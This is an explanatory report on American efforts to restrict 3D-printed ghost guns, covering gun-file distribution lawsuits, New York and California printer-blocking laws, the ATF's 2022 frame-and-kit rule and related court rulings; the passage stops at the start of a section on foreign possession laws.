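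Cody Wilson, the founder of Defense Distributed, told Courthouse News that the ruling was "a purposeful evasion of the question". His criticism is partly fair, because the plaintiffs had described what CAD and CAM files do and stressed that neither kind runs by itself. But they never connected that description to particular files, which they could have done in a few pages. They had chosen to argue that all code is speech. Their complaint gave little detail, which was enough to test that theory but not the narrower theory that some gun files are speech.

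The plaintiffs also argued that the statute was too vague because a file that "may be used" by one programmer may be useless to another. A criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. Krause replied that the statute does not depend on the recipient's skill. It applies to a limited class of files, and a jury can decide as a question of fact whether a given file can program a printer to make a gun part. In a doubtful case, the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the file can do so. That works well for a finished design but gives less guidance to someone sharing a rough model that needs hours of editing, because Krause did not say how much further work would take a file outside the ban.

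The Second Amendment claim failed at an even earlier stage. The plaintiffs lacked standing because none of them had alleged that the statute stopped them from printing a gun they wanted to make.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

On 10 April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). On 10 August, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation asked the Supreme Court to hear it. The Court chooses most of its cases, and a disagreement between appeals courts, known as a circuit split, is one of the best reasons for it to take one.

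Defense Distributed alleges two circuit splits. The first is over whether the New Jersey court had to return the case to Texas. The second is over whether a publisher must prove that code is expressive before the First Amendment applies. The Third Circuit does disagree with the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger* on the second question, since Krause explicitly rejected *Junger*'s reasoning.

The company is less convincing when it claims a broad consensus against the Third Circuit. It counts *Corley* on its side, although the Second Circuit also said there that some communication through code is not speech. It cites a 2022 remark by the D.C. Circuit that the other appeals courts agreed, but nobody in that case had disputed the point. Winning on First Amendment coverage would not by itself strike down New Jersey's ban. The lower courts would still have to decide how strong a justification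 the state needs, and the DVD law in *Corley* survived intermediate scrutiny.

New Jersey initially waived its right to respond to the petition. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184, the Court requested a response on 24 September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. As of 2 December, the Court had not decided whether to hear the case. The Court rarely takes a case without a response from the other side, so the request kept review possible but is little guide to the petition's chances.

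### California sues publishers in Florida

California has banned distributing gun code to unlicensed people since 2023, mainly through civil penalties. On 6 February 2026, six days before the Third Circuit ruled, California's attorney general and San Francisco's city attorney sued two Florida organisations and three men connected with them. One of the organisations is CTRLPEW, a company that publishes and links to gun designs.

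| | New Jersey | California |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted files | CAD files and other digital models that may be used to program a 3D printer to make guns or parts | CAD files, CAM files and other digital models for making guns and certain parts |
| Restricted recipients | People in the state who are not registered or licensed manufacturers | People in the state without a manufacturer's licence |
| Penalty | Prosecution for a second-degree crime | Up to $25,000 per violation, court orders, and damages for some injuries |
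| Related conduct | Advertising or offering a file counts as distributing it | Since January 2026, knowingly or recklessly promoting or facilitating unlawful gunmaking |

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the defendants of supplying files for more than 150 designs of guns and prohibited accessories. An analyst in the office downloaded all the available files in June 2024, the new designs in March 2025, and the full collection again in January 2026. The analyst used a California internet address and was never blocked or asked for a licence on the file pages. State staff then used one of the files to build a working handgun in about eight and a half hours.

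California's lawyers have to show that a California court has power over defendants in Florida. They argue that the defendants sought out Californians by offering a design described as legal in California, selling merchandise aimed at Californians and accepting their donations. The defendants reply that their jokes about California are political speech and that they do all their publishing in Florida.

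CTRLPEW and its manager, Alexander Holladay, responded by suing the California officials in federal court in Florida. On 27 February that court refused them temporary protection. It called the Third Circuit's approach "persuasive" and applied the five factors. It found too few facts about the files, much as Krause had.

The publishers tried again in May with a far more detailed account. CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) calls their models "digital sculptures" and notes that they contain no machine instructions. Its main example is a model of a pistol frame covered in satire of Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro, including a cartoon portrait and a joke about serial numbers. The complaint says most users look at the models on a screen and hunt for hidden details.

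A court could reasonably find that satirical frame expressive. But it would be odd if a publisher could bring any gun file under the First Amendment by adding a cartoon. The satire also doesn't explain why people need the printable version. Another plaintiff in the lawsuit wants an unpublished file from Holladay for its function. His printed gun has broken three times, and he wants to make a stronger part.

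By May 2026, California had asked the San Francisco court for a preliminary injunction against the Florida defendants. The publishers had asked the Florida court only to stop California from applying its laws to what they do in Florida, not to halt the San Francisco case.

### Reaching publishers in other states

State law can change the behaviour of an identifiable publisher with a business and something to lose. Defense Distributed, which is in Texas, screens out unlicensed people in New Jersey. Holladay says he has stopped publishing new gun designs altogether because of California's lawsuit. Showing harm helps him in that case, but the threat of $25,000 per violation makes his claim believable.

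The ban alone did much less. California had already banned distribution when the state's analyst first downloaded the whole collection in June 2024, and the files were still online in January 2026. People in California needed no special skill to get them. Even the publishers who have since stopped releasing new designs say their older ones remained accessible after the state sued.

Blocking downloads by location would help only partly. CTRLPEW argues that it cannot reliably tell whether an anonymous visitor is in California, is using a VPN, or holds a licence. Defense Distributed's screening suggests that a publisher can at least try, although there are no figures on how many New Jersey residents get past it. Someone it turns away can also ask a friend in Pennsylvania to send the file. Sending it would be a crime, but the police would be unlikely to find out.

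A state can stop physical goods at its borders more easily than files. In April 2025 a San Diego court temporarily barred the sale of a computer-controlled milling machine in California. Giffords describes the case, against Defense Distributed and related businesses, in *People of the State of California v. Coast Runner Industries, Inc*. A seller has to ship a machine to an address, and California can check whether deliveries continue.

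A doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause also limits how much states can interfere with trade in other states. KSL's *Judge blocks California from suing makers of 'abnormally dangerous' guns* reports that in February 2024 a federal judge temporarily blocked part of a California law on such guns because it directly regulated sales outside California. New Jersey's file ban is easier to defend, since it applies only when the recipient is in New Jersey. But the plaintiffs did not pursue their Commerce Clause claim on appeal, so the Third Circuit never ruled on it. California's newer ban on "promoting" or "facilitating" unlawful gunmaking carries more legal risk, because a court could read it to cover a general guide written in Florida for readers everywhere.

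A state that threatens a publisher in another state may also have to defend itself in court there. The Fifth Circuit held in 2020 that New Jersey's attorney general could be sued in Texas because he had directed his enforcement efforts there. New Jersey got the case moved after years of argument.

None of these legal tools works well against an anonymous uploader or a publisher abroad. New Jersey can more easily use the other half of its statute to prosecute a resident who prints a gun without a licence, because police may find the printer or the gun. According to CTRLPEW, California's lawyers have told the San Francisco court that they may need internet providers and social media platforms to carry out any order they win against the Florida websites. A platform could remove a file without knowing who uploaded it, but unless it limited the removal to California, people in Florida would lose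 access too.

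## Automatic blocking by file-sharing sites and 3D printers

A website can delete a gun file without finding the person who uploaded it, and a printer that blocked the file could stop someone who already had a copy. New York has pursued both approaches. In 2025 the Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, pressed companies to block guns voluntarily, and in 2026 the state passed the first American law requiring blocking technology in 3D printers. Both measures depend on software that can distinguish gun parts from the far more numerous harmless objects that people share and print.

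### Thingiverse's screening

Thingiverse, a free library of printable designs that many schools use, banned weapons after a controversy over gun designs in 2011. Make's *Thingiverse Cracks Down on Firearm Parts* describes the site removing several gun parts in 2012 under a rule that had gone "largely unenforced". Even a quick removal could come too late. Someone uploaded the Liberator files during Defense Distributed's lawsuit against the State Department, and the site took them down after about 90 minutes. By then more than 115 people had downloaded them, according to *Free For All! Liberator 3D Printable Gun Files Are Currently Being Downloaded*.

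ABC News' *Digital design firm agrees to block 3D guns* (2025) reports that in 2025 investigators from Bragg's office and the New York police found hundreds of CAD files for printed weapons on Thingiverse. Bragg had been writing to 3D printing companies since March. He asked Creality, a Chinese printer manufacturer, to remove weapon files from its own file-sharing site and to install software that would stop its printers from making guns. In July he asked another Chinese manufacturer, Bambu Lab, to turn on similar software by default and to change its user agreement to ban making illegal weapons. The companies could refuse these requests. Other prosecutors, including the Harris County District Attorney in Texas, have made similar ones.

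Thingiverse agreed to screen uploads for gun files. Tom's Hardware's *We spoke with Thingiverse about its new AI-driven ghost gun detection* describes how an AI tool flags suspicious uploads and a member of staff decides whether to remove them. The site forbids working firearms, critical gun parts and accessories that make a gun deadlier. It allows costume props, airsoft models and toys, so the reviewer often has to judge whether something that looks like a gun would work as one.

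Bragg's office later tested the site and said a significant number of the files were gone. ABC News doesn't say how many files the new system removed or missed, or how many were uploaded again. The test therefore shows that gun files became harder to find on the site, but not how much harder.

Gun files removed from one site are still available on others. Slashdot's *Leading 3D Printing Site Bans Firearm Files* quotes The Register, a technology news site, which predicted that the removals were therefore unlikely to slow the spread of printed weapons. In 2019, the discussion site Reddit banned a group that designed printable guns, and within two weeks the group had more than 500 members on another service (The Trace, 2019). The operators of the dedicated gun-file websites that California sued in February 2026 have no wish to screen their collections.

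Bragg's office conceded that removals would not stop ghost guns and said it wanted to make the designs harder to find. That is a reasonable aim for a general site with millions of visitors, some of whom might come across a gun design while looking for something else, but it does little to stop people who know where else to look.

### New York's printer law

The printer law was part of Governor Kathy Hochul's 2026–27 budget, and the bill was enacted on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). Once the main rule takes effect, nobody may sell or deliver a 3D printer in New York unless it has "blocking technology". The printer must refuse every job until software has checked the file and found that it would not produce a firearm or an illegal firearm part. Those parts include unfinished frames and receivers, other major components, and conversion devices.

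The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines "printer" to include computer-controlled cutting machines, with no exception for machines that could hardly make a gun. The digital-rights group EFF points out that proposals of this kind would apply even to printers that use chocolate.

The legislature left decisions about how the software should work to a working group of experts in fields such as 3D printing, artificial intelligence and gun regulation. State agencies must convene the group within 90 days of the law taking effect, and the group has a year to recommend minimum standards. The state's criminal justice division then has nine months to issue rules, and the sales ban begins a year after that. If everyone takes the full time allowed, the ban will start around the middle of 2029.

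New York's ban may also never take effect. It depends on blocking technology, and if the working group reports that this technology is "not technologically feasible", the state need not issue rules until the group changes its mind.

The division may also build a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer manufacturers and software developers, who need examples to test their software against. But the library would be a well-organised collection of the files the state wants to keep from the public, and a leak would be as permanent as any other release. The law requires the division to guard against unauthorised access and forbids users from passing on the library's contents.

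Under the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), the attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales and make the seller return the money, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. A civil penalty of $5,000 per product applies only to a "gun industry member", a term from the state's law on gun businesses, so an ordinary electronics shop would probably face lawsuits but not that fine. Neither section makes it an offence for an owner to switch the blocking off.

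### California's bill

Early versions of California's Assembly Bill 2047 were stricter than later ones. They would have required the state to list approved printers and manufacturers to vouch for each model, and would have made it a crime to disable the blocking software in order to make guns. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* noted that this criminal provision went further than parallel bills in New York, Washington and Colorado.

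The legislature removed all of that before the final vote. One version dropped even the sales ban, which a later amendment restored, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* called the result "considerably diluted" but still urged readers to oppose it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 26 September 2026, and it became chapter 461 of that year's statutes (GovBuddy, *AB 2047*, 2026).

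Under the final law, the sales ban depends on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards. From July 2027, the California Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology that shows the technology is feasible. If it has, the department has two years to issue its own requirements, and the ban follows a year later. If a standard is ready by July 2027, the ban could start in mid-2030, or sooner if the department works quickly. If no standard exists by 1 July 2029, the department may stop checking.

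| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirements | State criminal justice division, after a working group's advice | Department of Justice, after an ASTM standard |
| Start of sales ban | One year after the rules, probably 2029 or later | One year after the requirements, probably 2030 or later |
| If the technology is not ready | No rules until the working group finds it feasible | Department may stop checking in July 2029 |
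| Main exemption | Buyers with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, once the attorney general approves | Printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry |
| Penalty | Court orders, repayment and damages, plus $5,000 per product for gun businesses | The act makes the sale unlawful but sets no fine |

*Leading the Way* (2026), a statement from Moms Demand Action, a gun-control group allied with Everytown, described the bill as "requiring consumer 3D printers" to block gun printing. The bill requires this only if ASTM, a standards body, acts first. As of December 2026, shops in both states could still sell printers without blocking software.

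### How software recognises a gun part

The simplest method compares each file with a list of known gun files. The software calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and checks whether it matches the hash of any file on the list. This takes little computing power and rarely blocks a harmless file by mistake. But any change to a file changes its hash. Weinberg (2026), who used to oversee trust and safety at a large 3D printing service, notes that a tiny alteration with no effect on how the part works would prevent a match.

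Geometric comparison is harder to fool. The software measures an object's shape, dimensions and other structural features and blocks anything that closely resembles a known gun part. Someone has to decide how close a resemblance should trigger a block. A looser threshold catches more altered designs but also blocks more harmless parts, such as hinges and brackets.

No threshold removes the problem entirely, because gun parts are ordinary mechanical parts. Weinberg points out that the switch for a gun's safety looks much like a switch for a door, and even expensive engineering software can't identify what a part is for. A developer could add a simulation to estimate whether the printed object would survive the forces in a firearm, but many harmless parts also have to be strong. 3D Printing Journal's *Six levels of 3D printer security against 3D-printed guns* predicts that such a simulation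 would slow down printing and cause false alarms of its own.

Checking the file at the printer is harder still, because the printer usually receives only the movement instructions. EFF shows a simple rectangular part that takes 173,490 lines of instructions. To compare that part with a library, software must first reconstruct its shape from the movements. EFF says the small computers inside many printers cannot do this.

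That leaves two other places to run the check. The printer could send every job to a remote server, which requires an internet connection and gives somebody else a copy of whatever the owner prints. Or the check could run in the slicer, the program that turns a design into machine instructions. The printer would then have to reject instructions from any other slicer, because otherwise users could switch programs.

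People in the industry disagree about how advanced the technology is. A representative of Physna, which develops shape-search software, told the Associated Press that geometric search was "mature" and ready for this use (ABC News, *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, 2026). Weinberg wrote in February 2026 that software able to distinguish a gun part from a hinge did not exist. Both could be right about different tasks, since finding similar shapes in a library is easier than identifying a part that its designer has altered to escape detection. Physna also has an interest in selling the technology.

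Bragg recommended a Spanish program called 3D GUN'T as a model. It is supposed to combine a library of known guns with AI that recognises gun-like shapes, but All3DP's *Lawmakers vs Logic* found only a 2024 press release about it. 3D Printing Industry's *Thingiverse Reboot Targets Creator Pay Tools and Tighter AI Controls* gives a discouraging example from another kind of detection. It reports that in 2026 Thingiverse's new owners said they did not use automated detection to find AI-generated models, because 3D shapes were difficult to classify reliably and mistakes would harm legitimate designers.

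### Why false alarms outnumber detections

Even accurate software would mostly block harmless prints, because so few prints are gun parts. Nobody has published real figures, but suppose that the printers under a state's law run 10 million jobs a year and that 1,000 of those are gun parts. If the software caught 90% of the gun parts and wrongly blocked 0.1% of everything else, it would block 900 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless prints.

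The software would block 900 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless jobs (0.1% of 9,999,000), so only about 8% of the blocked jobs would be gun parts. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gun parts blocked | Harmless jobs blocked | Gun parts as a share of blocked jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| Ten times as many gun-part jobs | 9,000 | about 10,000 | 47% |
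| Disguised files halve the detection rate | 450 | about 10,000 | 4% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

Wrongly blocking 10,000 jobs out of 10 million would be tolerable for most owners, but some would be affected far more than others. The software would block the same harmless design every time anyone tried to print it, so people who make film props, toy blasters or certain machine parts would run into the block constantly. A manufacturer could fix some of these errors by adding popular harmless designs to a list of exceptions, but that would not help someone printing a new design of their own.

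Thingiverse has an easier job because it can check each design once, at upload, however many people later print it. At the same 0.1% error rate, a scan of its entire library of six million objects would wrongly flag about 6,000, which staff could review over time. Home printers have no such reviewers, so an owner whose print was wrongly blocked would have to appeal to the manufacturer, if it offered appeals.

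### Casual users and determined ones

Much of the push for printer laws comes from Everytown, whose July 2025 report asked manufacturers to block gun files and legislators to require it, according to Fabbaloo's *Why US States Are Pursuing 3D Printer Gun-Detection Laws*. Everytown accepts that determined lawbreakers will still find the files, but concludes that the most effective step would be to stop the machines from printing them. This is a forecast, because no state has yet enforced such a rule.

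The case for automatic blocking is strongest for people who would not go to much trouble to make a gun. A Manhattan prosecutor said in 2024 that around half of the defendants her office had interviewed on related charges had learned about ghost guns from YouTube (amNY, 2024). Some of them might have given up if a new printer had blocked the job. 3D Printing Industry's *3D Printer Gun Screening Laws Tested by Technical and Enforcement Doubts* reports a similar argument from supporters of technical safeguards, who say that even imperfect obstacles can deter opportunists and help police trace guns.

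Weinberg thinks blocking by printers would be too small an obstacle to matter, though he does not object to gun control. Supporters often compare printer blocking with the systems that stop office printers from copying banknotes. He replies that fairly few companies make office printers, and that they discourage customers from modifying them. Desktop 3D printers descend from open-source designs, and their owners expect to change both the parts and the software. Most run open-source software, so an update could remove the check, and an owner who installed it for some other reason might never notice.

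This also weakens the argument about casual users. Altering a gun file so that it passes inspection may take skill, but as EFF points out, anyone who can print a gun today could then download the altered version. AI models with their safeguards removed spread in the same way. Printer blocking would probably still stop some teenagers using a family printer, at least for a while. The number will depend on whether the people who publish gun files also publish versions that get through, which they have strong reason to do.

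People could also get around the law by using older printers. Bill Decker, head of the Association of 3D Printing, says there are over 3 million 3D printers worldwide, whereas Thingiverse's chief executive says the industry sells about 5 million a year. They must be counting different things, but by either figure people will own millions of printers without blocking software by 2029. Both states' bans apply to second-hand sales, but neither requires people to give up printers they already own. Decker told the Associated Press that his association supports the legislation but that "it's not going to work".

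Privacy is a more serious objection to some designs than to others. According to Tom's Hardware, 3D GUN'T could use a printer's camera to look for gun-shaped objects and send personal data to the authorities. The New York and California laws require the software to evaluate a file and refuse it if necessary, which it could do on the owner's computer without sending data to anyone. Neither law requires camera monitoring or reports to the authorities.

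However, a check on the owner's computer works only if the printer rejects other software, and EFF objects to the control this would give manufacturers. Owners would depend on the manufacturer's slicer even if it was out of date or the company had closed, and the manufacturer could make them buy its own materials. EFF also warns that once every printer has to inspect files, companies and governments will want to block other things, such as spare parts that allegedly infringe a trademark. Neither state's law authorises that, but printers would already be able to do it if a later legislature wanted it.

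Weinberg prefers laws about guns and harmful conduct to laws about general-purpose machines. In 2022 he welcomed federal rule changes that treated homemade guns the same whether people printed, milled or assembled them. His only objection was that officials had singled out 3D printing.

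## The federal rule on unfinished gun parts and kits

ATF issued the federal rule changes that Weinberg welcomed, and they took effect in August 2022. They mainly concern companies that sell nearly finished guns by mail. The Supreme Court upheld the two most disputed provisions in March 2025, but in August 2026 a Texas judge barred ATF from enforcing them against Defense Distributed. The rule still applies to most other sellers.

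### Parts that were not yet guns

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires people in the business of making, importing or selling firearms to hold a federal licence and keep records. Makers must add serial numbers, and dealers must run background checks on buyers. These duties apply only to items that meet the act's definition of "firearm", which includes any weapon that fires, is designed to fire or "may readily be converted" to fire, and the frame or receiver of such a weapon.

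By the 2010s, companies were selling frames and receivers that needed only a little more work, which they often called "80%" frames or receivers, although the percentage has no legal meaning. They argued that an unfinished frame was only a piece of plastic or metal, so they could mail it to anyone. Some sold kits that included the frame and every other part of a pistol. Hobbyists enjoyed building the kits, but Everytown points out that children and people with felony convictions could also order them online without proving who they were.

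ATF had accepted part of the sellers' argument. It classified products one at a time, according to how complete they were. It told Polymer80, a Nevada company that became the best-known seller, that some of its unfinished frames were not firearms. But ATF considered complete kits to be firearms, and in December 2020 its agents searched Polymer80's premises over one of them. By 2021 police were asking ATF to trace more than 19,000 ghost guns a year, and the traces almost always failed.

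### What the 2022 rule covers

ATF reinterpreted the word "firearm" so that existing duties applied to more of the products companies were selling. It did not create a new crime or ban any product.

Under the rule, an unfinished frame or receiver counts as a firearm if its maker designed it to become a working one or someone could "readily" complete it. ATF decides what counts as "readily" using eight factors: time, ease, expertise, equipment, the availability of other parts, expense, the scope of the work and feasibility. It may consider other factors, and gives none a fixed weight. Raw material does not count as a firearm until it is "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon, so a plain block of aluminium is exempt.

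ATF applies a similar test to kits. If the buyer can readily turn the contents into a working gun, the whole kit counts as a firearm, and the seller must have a licence, use serial numbers, keep sales records and run background checks.

Licensed dealers must also put a serial number on any homemade gun they take into stock, including a printed one. The rule requires them to keep sales records for as long as they stay in business. *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*, a summary of the agency's 2026 proposals, describes a plan to require dealers to keep the records for a fixed period of 20 or 30 years instead.

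TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) notes that the rule does not restrict guns that people print for their own use. A finished printed frame is a firearm, but the licensing and marking requirements apply to businesses. Someone with a felony conviction still commits a crime by possessing one, but there is no seller to run a background check.

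| Item | Status under the federal rule |
|---|---|
| Complete pistol kit that a novice can quickly assemble | Firearm |
| Nearly finished pistol frame | Firearm, even without tools |
| Partly machined AR-15 receiver with a jig or tools | Firearm |
| The same receiver on its own | Not a firearm |
| Unshaped block or casting | Not a firearm |
| Separate barrel, trigger or magazine | Not a firearm |
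| Frame that someone prints for personal use | Firearm, but the maker needs no licence or serial number |

### How tools and instructions change a part's status

A jig is a guide that fits around an unfinished part and shows the user where to cut or drill. It may let a beginner quickly finish a receiver they might otherwise ruin. The legal test is how readily someone could complete the part, so ATF considers any jigs, templates, tools and instructions the seller provides. It also looks at marketing material, because an advertisement can show what the seller designed the part to become.

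In December 2022 ATF announced that the common unfinished pistol frames were firearms even when sold without tools or a jig, because so little work remained to finish them. It was more lenient with AR-15 receivers. A partly machined receiver counts as a firearm only if the seller supplies tools or a jig with it, although the buyer can order those separately.

California and Giffords sued over this loophole. In February 2024 a federal judge agreed that ATF's interpretation was arbitrary. Stempel (2026), in *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords 'ghost guns' challenge*, reports that the Ninth Circuit unanimously dismissed the case on 21 August 2026. Judge Eric Tung wrote that most of the harm the plaintiffs alleged had occurred before the rule and that they could not sue on "speculation" about what wrongdoers might do. The court therefore did not decide whether the distinction made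 sense.

It makes some sense for a single sale, because a seller cannot know what the buyer already owns, but much less when one company sells the receiver and another sells the jig. A computer-controlled cutting machine creates the same difficulty. With a milling file, it can replace the jig and much of the user's skill, and the buyer can get the metal, the machine and the file from three different places.

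### *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

Gun companies, home gunsmiths and gun-rights groups challenged the rule in Texas before ATF could enforce it. They brought a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as a whole instead of its use against a particular product. They argued that the Gun Control Act covers no parts kits or unfinished frames, however close to completion. Judge Reed O'Connor agreed and cancelled the rule, and the Fifth Circuit largely upheld his decision.

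The Supreme Court reversed that result 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The challengers did not dispute that they had to show the rule, on its face, was inconsistent with the act, so the government could win by pointing to some products that the act clearly covers.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, used Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit as his example. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit turned it into a pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and public YouTube videos.

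Gorsuch first asked whether the unassembled kit was a "weapon". He reasoned that people often use the name of a manufactured object before it is finished, as when somebody buys a table from IKEA that still needs hours of assembly. The act treats a starter gun as a weapon, although it normally fires blanks and an untrained person needs to work on it for just under an hour before it can fire bullets. Gorsuch used that time to measure what "readily" means, and the Polymer80 kit took no longer to assemble.

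Unfinished frames were a harder question because the part of the act that covers frames omits the words "readily be converted". The challengers inferred that Congress meant only finished frames. Gorsuch replied that "frame", like "table", can describe an incomplete object, and that another section of the act requires serial numbers on the frames of incomplete weapons. ATF had also regulated some unfinished frames for decades. The challengers' lawyer conceded that they had no "quarrel" with that practice, and Gorsuch thought this concession nearly decided the issue.

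Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, argued that a kit without a working frame is not a weapon. He pointed to other laws that would be odd if applied to kits, such as a requirement to unload firearms before transporting them. Gorsuch answered that the act also defines silencers as firearms, even though they can't be unloaded either.

The majority did not decide where ATF's authority over kits ends. Gorsuch compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. Some kits will be too incomplete or too hard to assemble to count as weapons, and courts will have to decide which ones in later cases. The government had already conceded that ATF could not regulate barrels, triggers, stocks or magazines sold separately. The ruling therefore secured ATF's authority over the kits that are easiest to assemble but gave little guidance to a company selling a roughly shaped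 piece of metal. It also did not settle whether the rule violated the Constitution, because the challenge before the justices concerned only the act.

### The rule in December 2026

Companies have had to comply with the rule for most of the time since 2022. The Supreme Court restored it in August 2023, about a month after O'Connor's final judgment against it, according to a timeline from the Firearms Policy Coalition, one of the groups that sued. The vote was five to four. Gorsuch and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were among the four who would have left the rule suspended during the appeal, but both later voted to uphold it. In October 2023 the Court also overturned an order that had protected Defense Distributed and another seller.

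The Trump administration has defended the rule in court while considering changes to it. In a *Joint Status Report* (2026) filed on 2 April, government lawyers told O'Connor that ATF "plans to take agency action to amend" the rule. ATF sounded less certain in its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, updated on 7 May, which said that the agency was continuing its legal review and would publish a proposal if it found that changes were needed.

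Most of the challengers were content to wait for ATF, but Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation pressed their constitutional claims, and on 17 August O'Connor ruled for them. Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional* reports that O'Connor found the provisions on kits and unfinished frames too vague under the Fifth Amendment, because the eight factors came down to "guesswork and intuition" and nobody could tell when raw material became "clearly identifiable" as a gun part.

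He also found that they violated the Second Amendment. The Supreme Court requires modern gun laws to resemble the country's historical gun regulation. The government cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder, but O'Connor replied that those laws were meant to prevent accidents, whereas ATF wanted to trace guns and keep them from people barred from owning them. He added that private gunmaking was common in early America.

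The vagueness ruling is more persuasive for a half-shaped receiver than for a complete kit. A company selling half-shaped receivers has to guess how ATF will weigh eight factors, while sellers of kits like "Buy Build Shoot" have known since March 2025 that the act covers those kits. The Second Amendment ruling reaches further because it does not depend on how clear ATF's rule is. If higher courts adopted it, Congress could not fix the problem just by writing a more precise definition.

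O'Connor's narrow order protects Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's current and future members, and it covers only four Defense Distributed products: a pistol frame, a build kit, an unfinished receiver and a grip module. It appears to let the company sell those products without treating them as firearms under the two provisions. All3DP's *What This Week’s Texas Ruling Means for New York’s 3D Printer Gun* notes that state gun laws remain in force and that New York's printer law will require a similar line between harmless material and an unfinished gun part.

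The Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates’ trust* (2026) reported on 23 August that the Justice Department was still considering an appeal. The licensing system behind the rule is also being challenged. In *United States v. Deare* (2026), decided on 19 November, the Fifth Circuit held that the Second Amendment covers gun sales and sent a convicted seller's case back to the trial court for reconsideration. It did not strike down licensing or record-keeping, but if the seller eventually wins, classifying a kit as a firearm would have much less effect in the states the Fifth Circuit covers.

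### Lawsuits against kit makers

Cities began suing kit makers before ATF finished the rule. Los Angeles sued Polymer80 in 2021, arguing that the company's kits were already firearms under federal law and that selling them without background checks was a public nuisance and an unfair business practice. In 2023 Polymer80 and its founders agreed to pay $5 million and stop selling unserialised kits in California.

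The District of Columbia sued Polymer80 under consumer protection law, accusing it of falsely telling customers that its products were legal there. In 2022 a judge ordered the company to pay more than $4 million. In 2024 Polymer80 agreed to pay Baltimore $1.2 million and to stop selling ghost guns to Maryland residents. Press reports later that year said the company had closed. It had faced the federal rule, new state laws and several lawsuits at once, so it is unclear which of them caused the closure.

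A 2005 federal law protects gun companies from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their products. One exception applies when a company knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns and the violation causes the harm. The ATF rule helps plaintiffs use this exception. Once a kit is clearly a firearm, a company that ships it without a background check has broken a specific law, so plaintiffs no longer have to rely only on a general claim that the business was dangerous. Consumer protection claims can avoid part of the difficulty of suing because they concern what the company told its customers.

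These cases can cost a company enough to make it change its business, even if they never go to trial. They work less well against a seller with few assets, and a settlement binds only those who sign it.

### State serial-number laws

More than a dozen states regulate ghost guns, and many have stricter rules than ATF. Since 2018 California has required people to get a serial number from the state before making a gun, which also lets officials check whether they may own one. The state later banned most sales and possession of unfinished frames without serial numbers. New Jersey banned buying parts to make an unserialised gun in the same year it banned distributing gun files.

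Nevada, where Polymer80 was based, banned unserialised frames, including unfinished ones, in 2021. The company sued, arguing that the definition of an unfinished frame was too vague, and a trial judge agreed. The Nevada Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in 2024, finding that the words had ordinary meanings people could understand. Nevada's definition refers to how much of the machining is complete and doesn't use ATF's list of eight factors. A legislature can therefore regulate unfinished parts without leaving as much to an agency's judgement, although O'Connor's reasoning on the Second Amendment could still threaten such a law.

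State possession laws can apply to a homemade gun even if no company sold the frame. In a state like California, police who find an unserialised printed pistol can charge its owner without proving where the file came from. But somebody who wants an untraceable gun for a robbery is unlikely to ask the state for a serial number, so for that person the law mostly adds a charge after police find the gun. A hobbyist gunmaker who wants to stay within the law is much more likely to comply.

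### Sellers, files and the move to printing

A kit business is much easier to regulate than the publisher of a gun file. It needs stock, a way to take payments and a delivery service, and it has to advertise. An ATF agent can place an order, time how long it takes to finish the product and trace the parcel back to the sender. If the company stops shipping, its customers cannot copy the frames they already have the way they could copy a file.

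The rule also avoids the First Amendment dispute over gun files, since a plastic frame is not speech. But companies can redesign their products to fall just below the legal threshold by leaving out the jig, doing less of the machining or splitting a kit between several sellers. ATF then has to decide whether the rule covers each new product, and a vaguer test makes that decision easier for a company to challenge.

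People who once bought pistol kits can also get around the rule by printing the frame at home and ordering the other parts, which the rule leaves unregulated. But they have to find a file, own or borrow a printer and produce a frame strong enough to use, which is more trouble than buying a kit from Polymer80. Some will give up, and others may buy a stolen gun or ask a friend to buy one for them.

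How many people choose printing probably depends on why they wanted a kit. Hobbyists can buy a serialised kit from a licensed dealer and pass a background check. People who cannot pass one have the strongest reason to switch to printing, and when they do, ATF has no seller to inspect under its rule. To close that route through sales, the government would have to regulate barrels or slides as well as frames. ATF has conceded that it cannot regulate separate barrels under the present act, so Congress or a state legislature would have to do it.

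## Countries that punish possession of gun files

Many countries control gun parts more tightly than the United States does. A few have also made it a crime to possess a gun file, whereas New Jersey's file ban covers only distribution. Under a possession law, police can charge a person who has the file even if its publisher is anonymous or abroad, but they first have to find out who has it.

### What the laws forbid

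| Place | Forbidden conduct | Required state of mind | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
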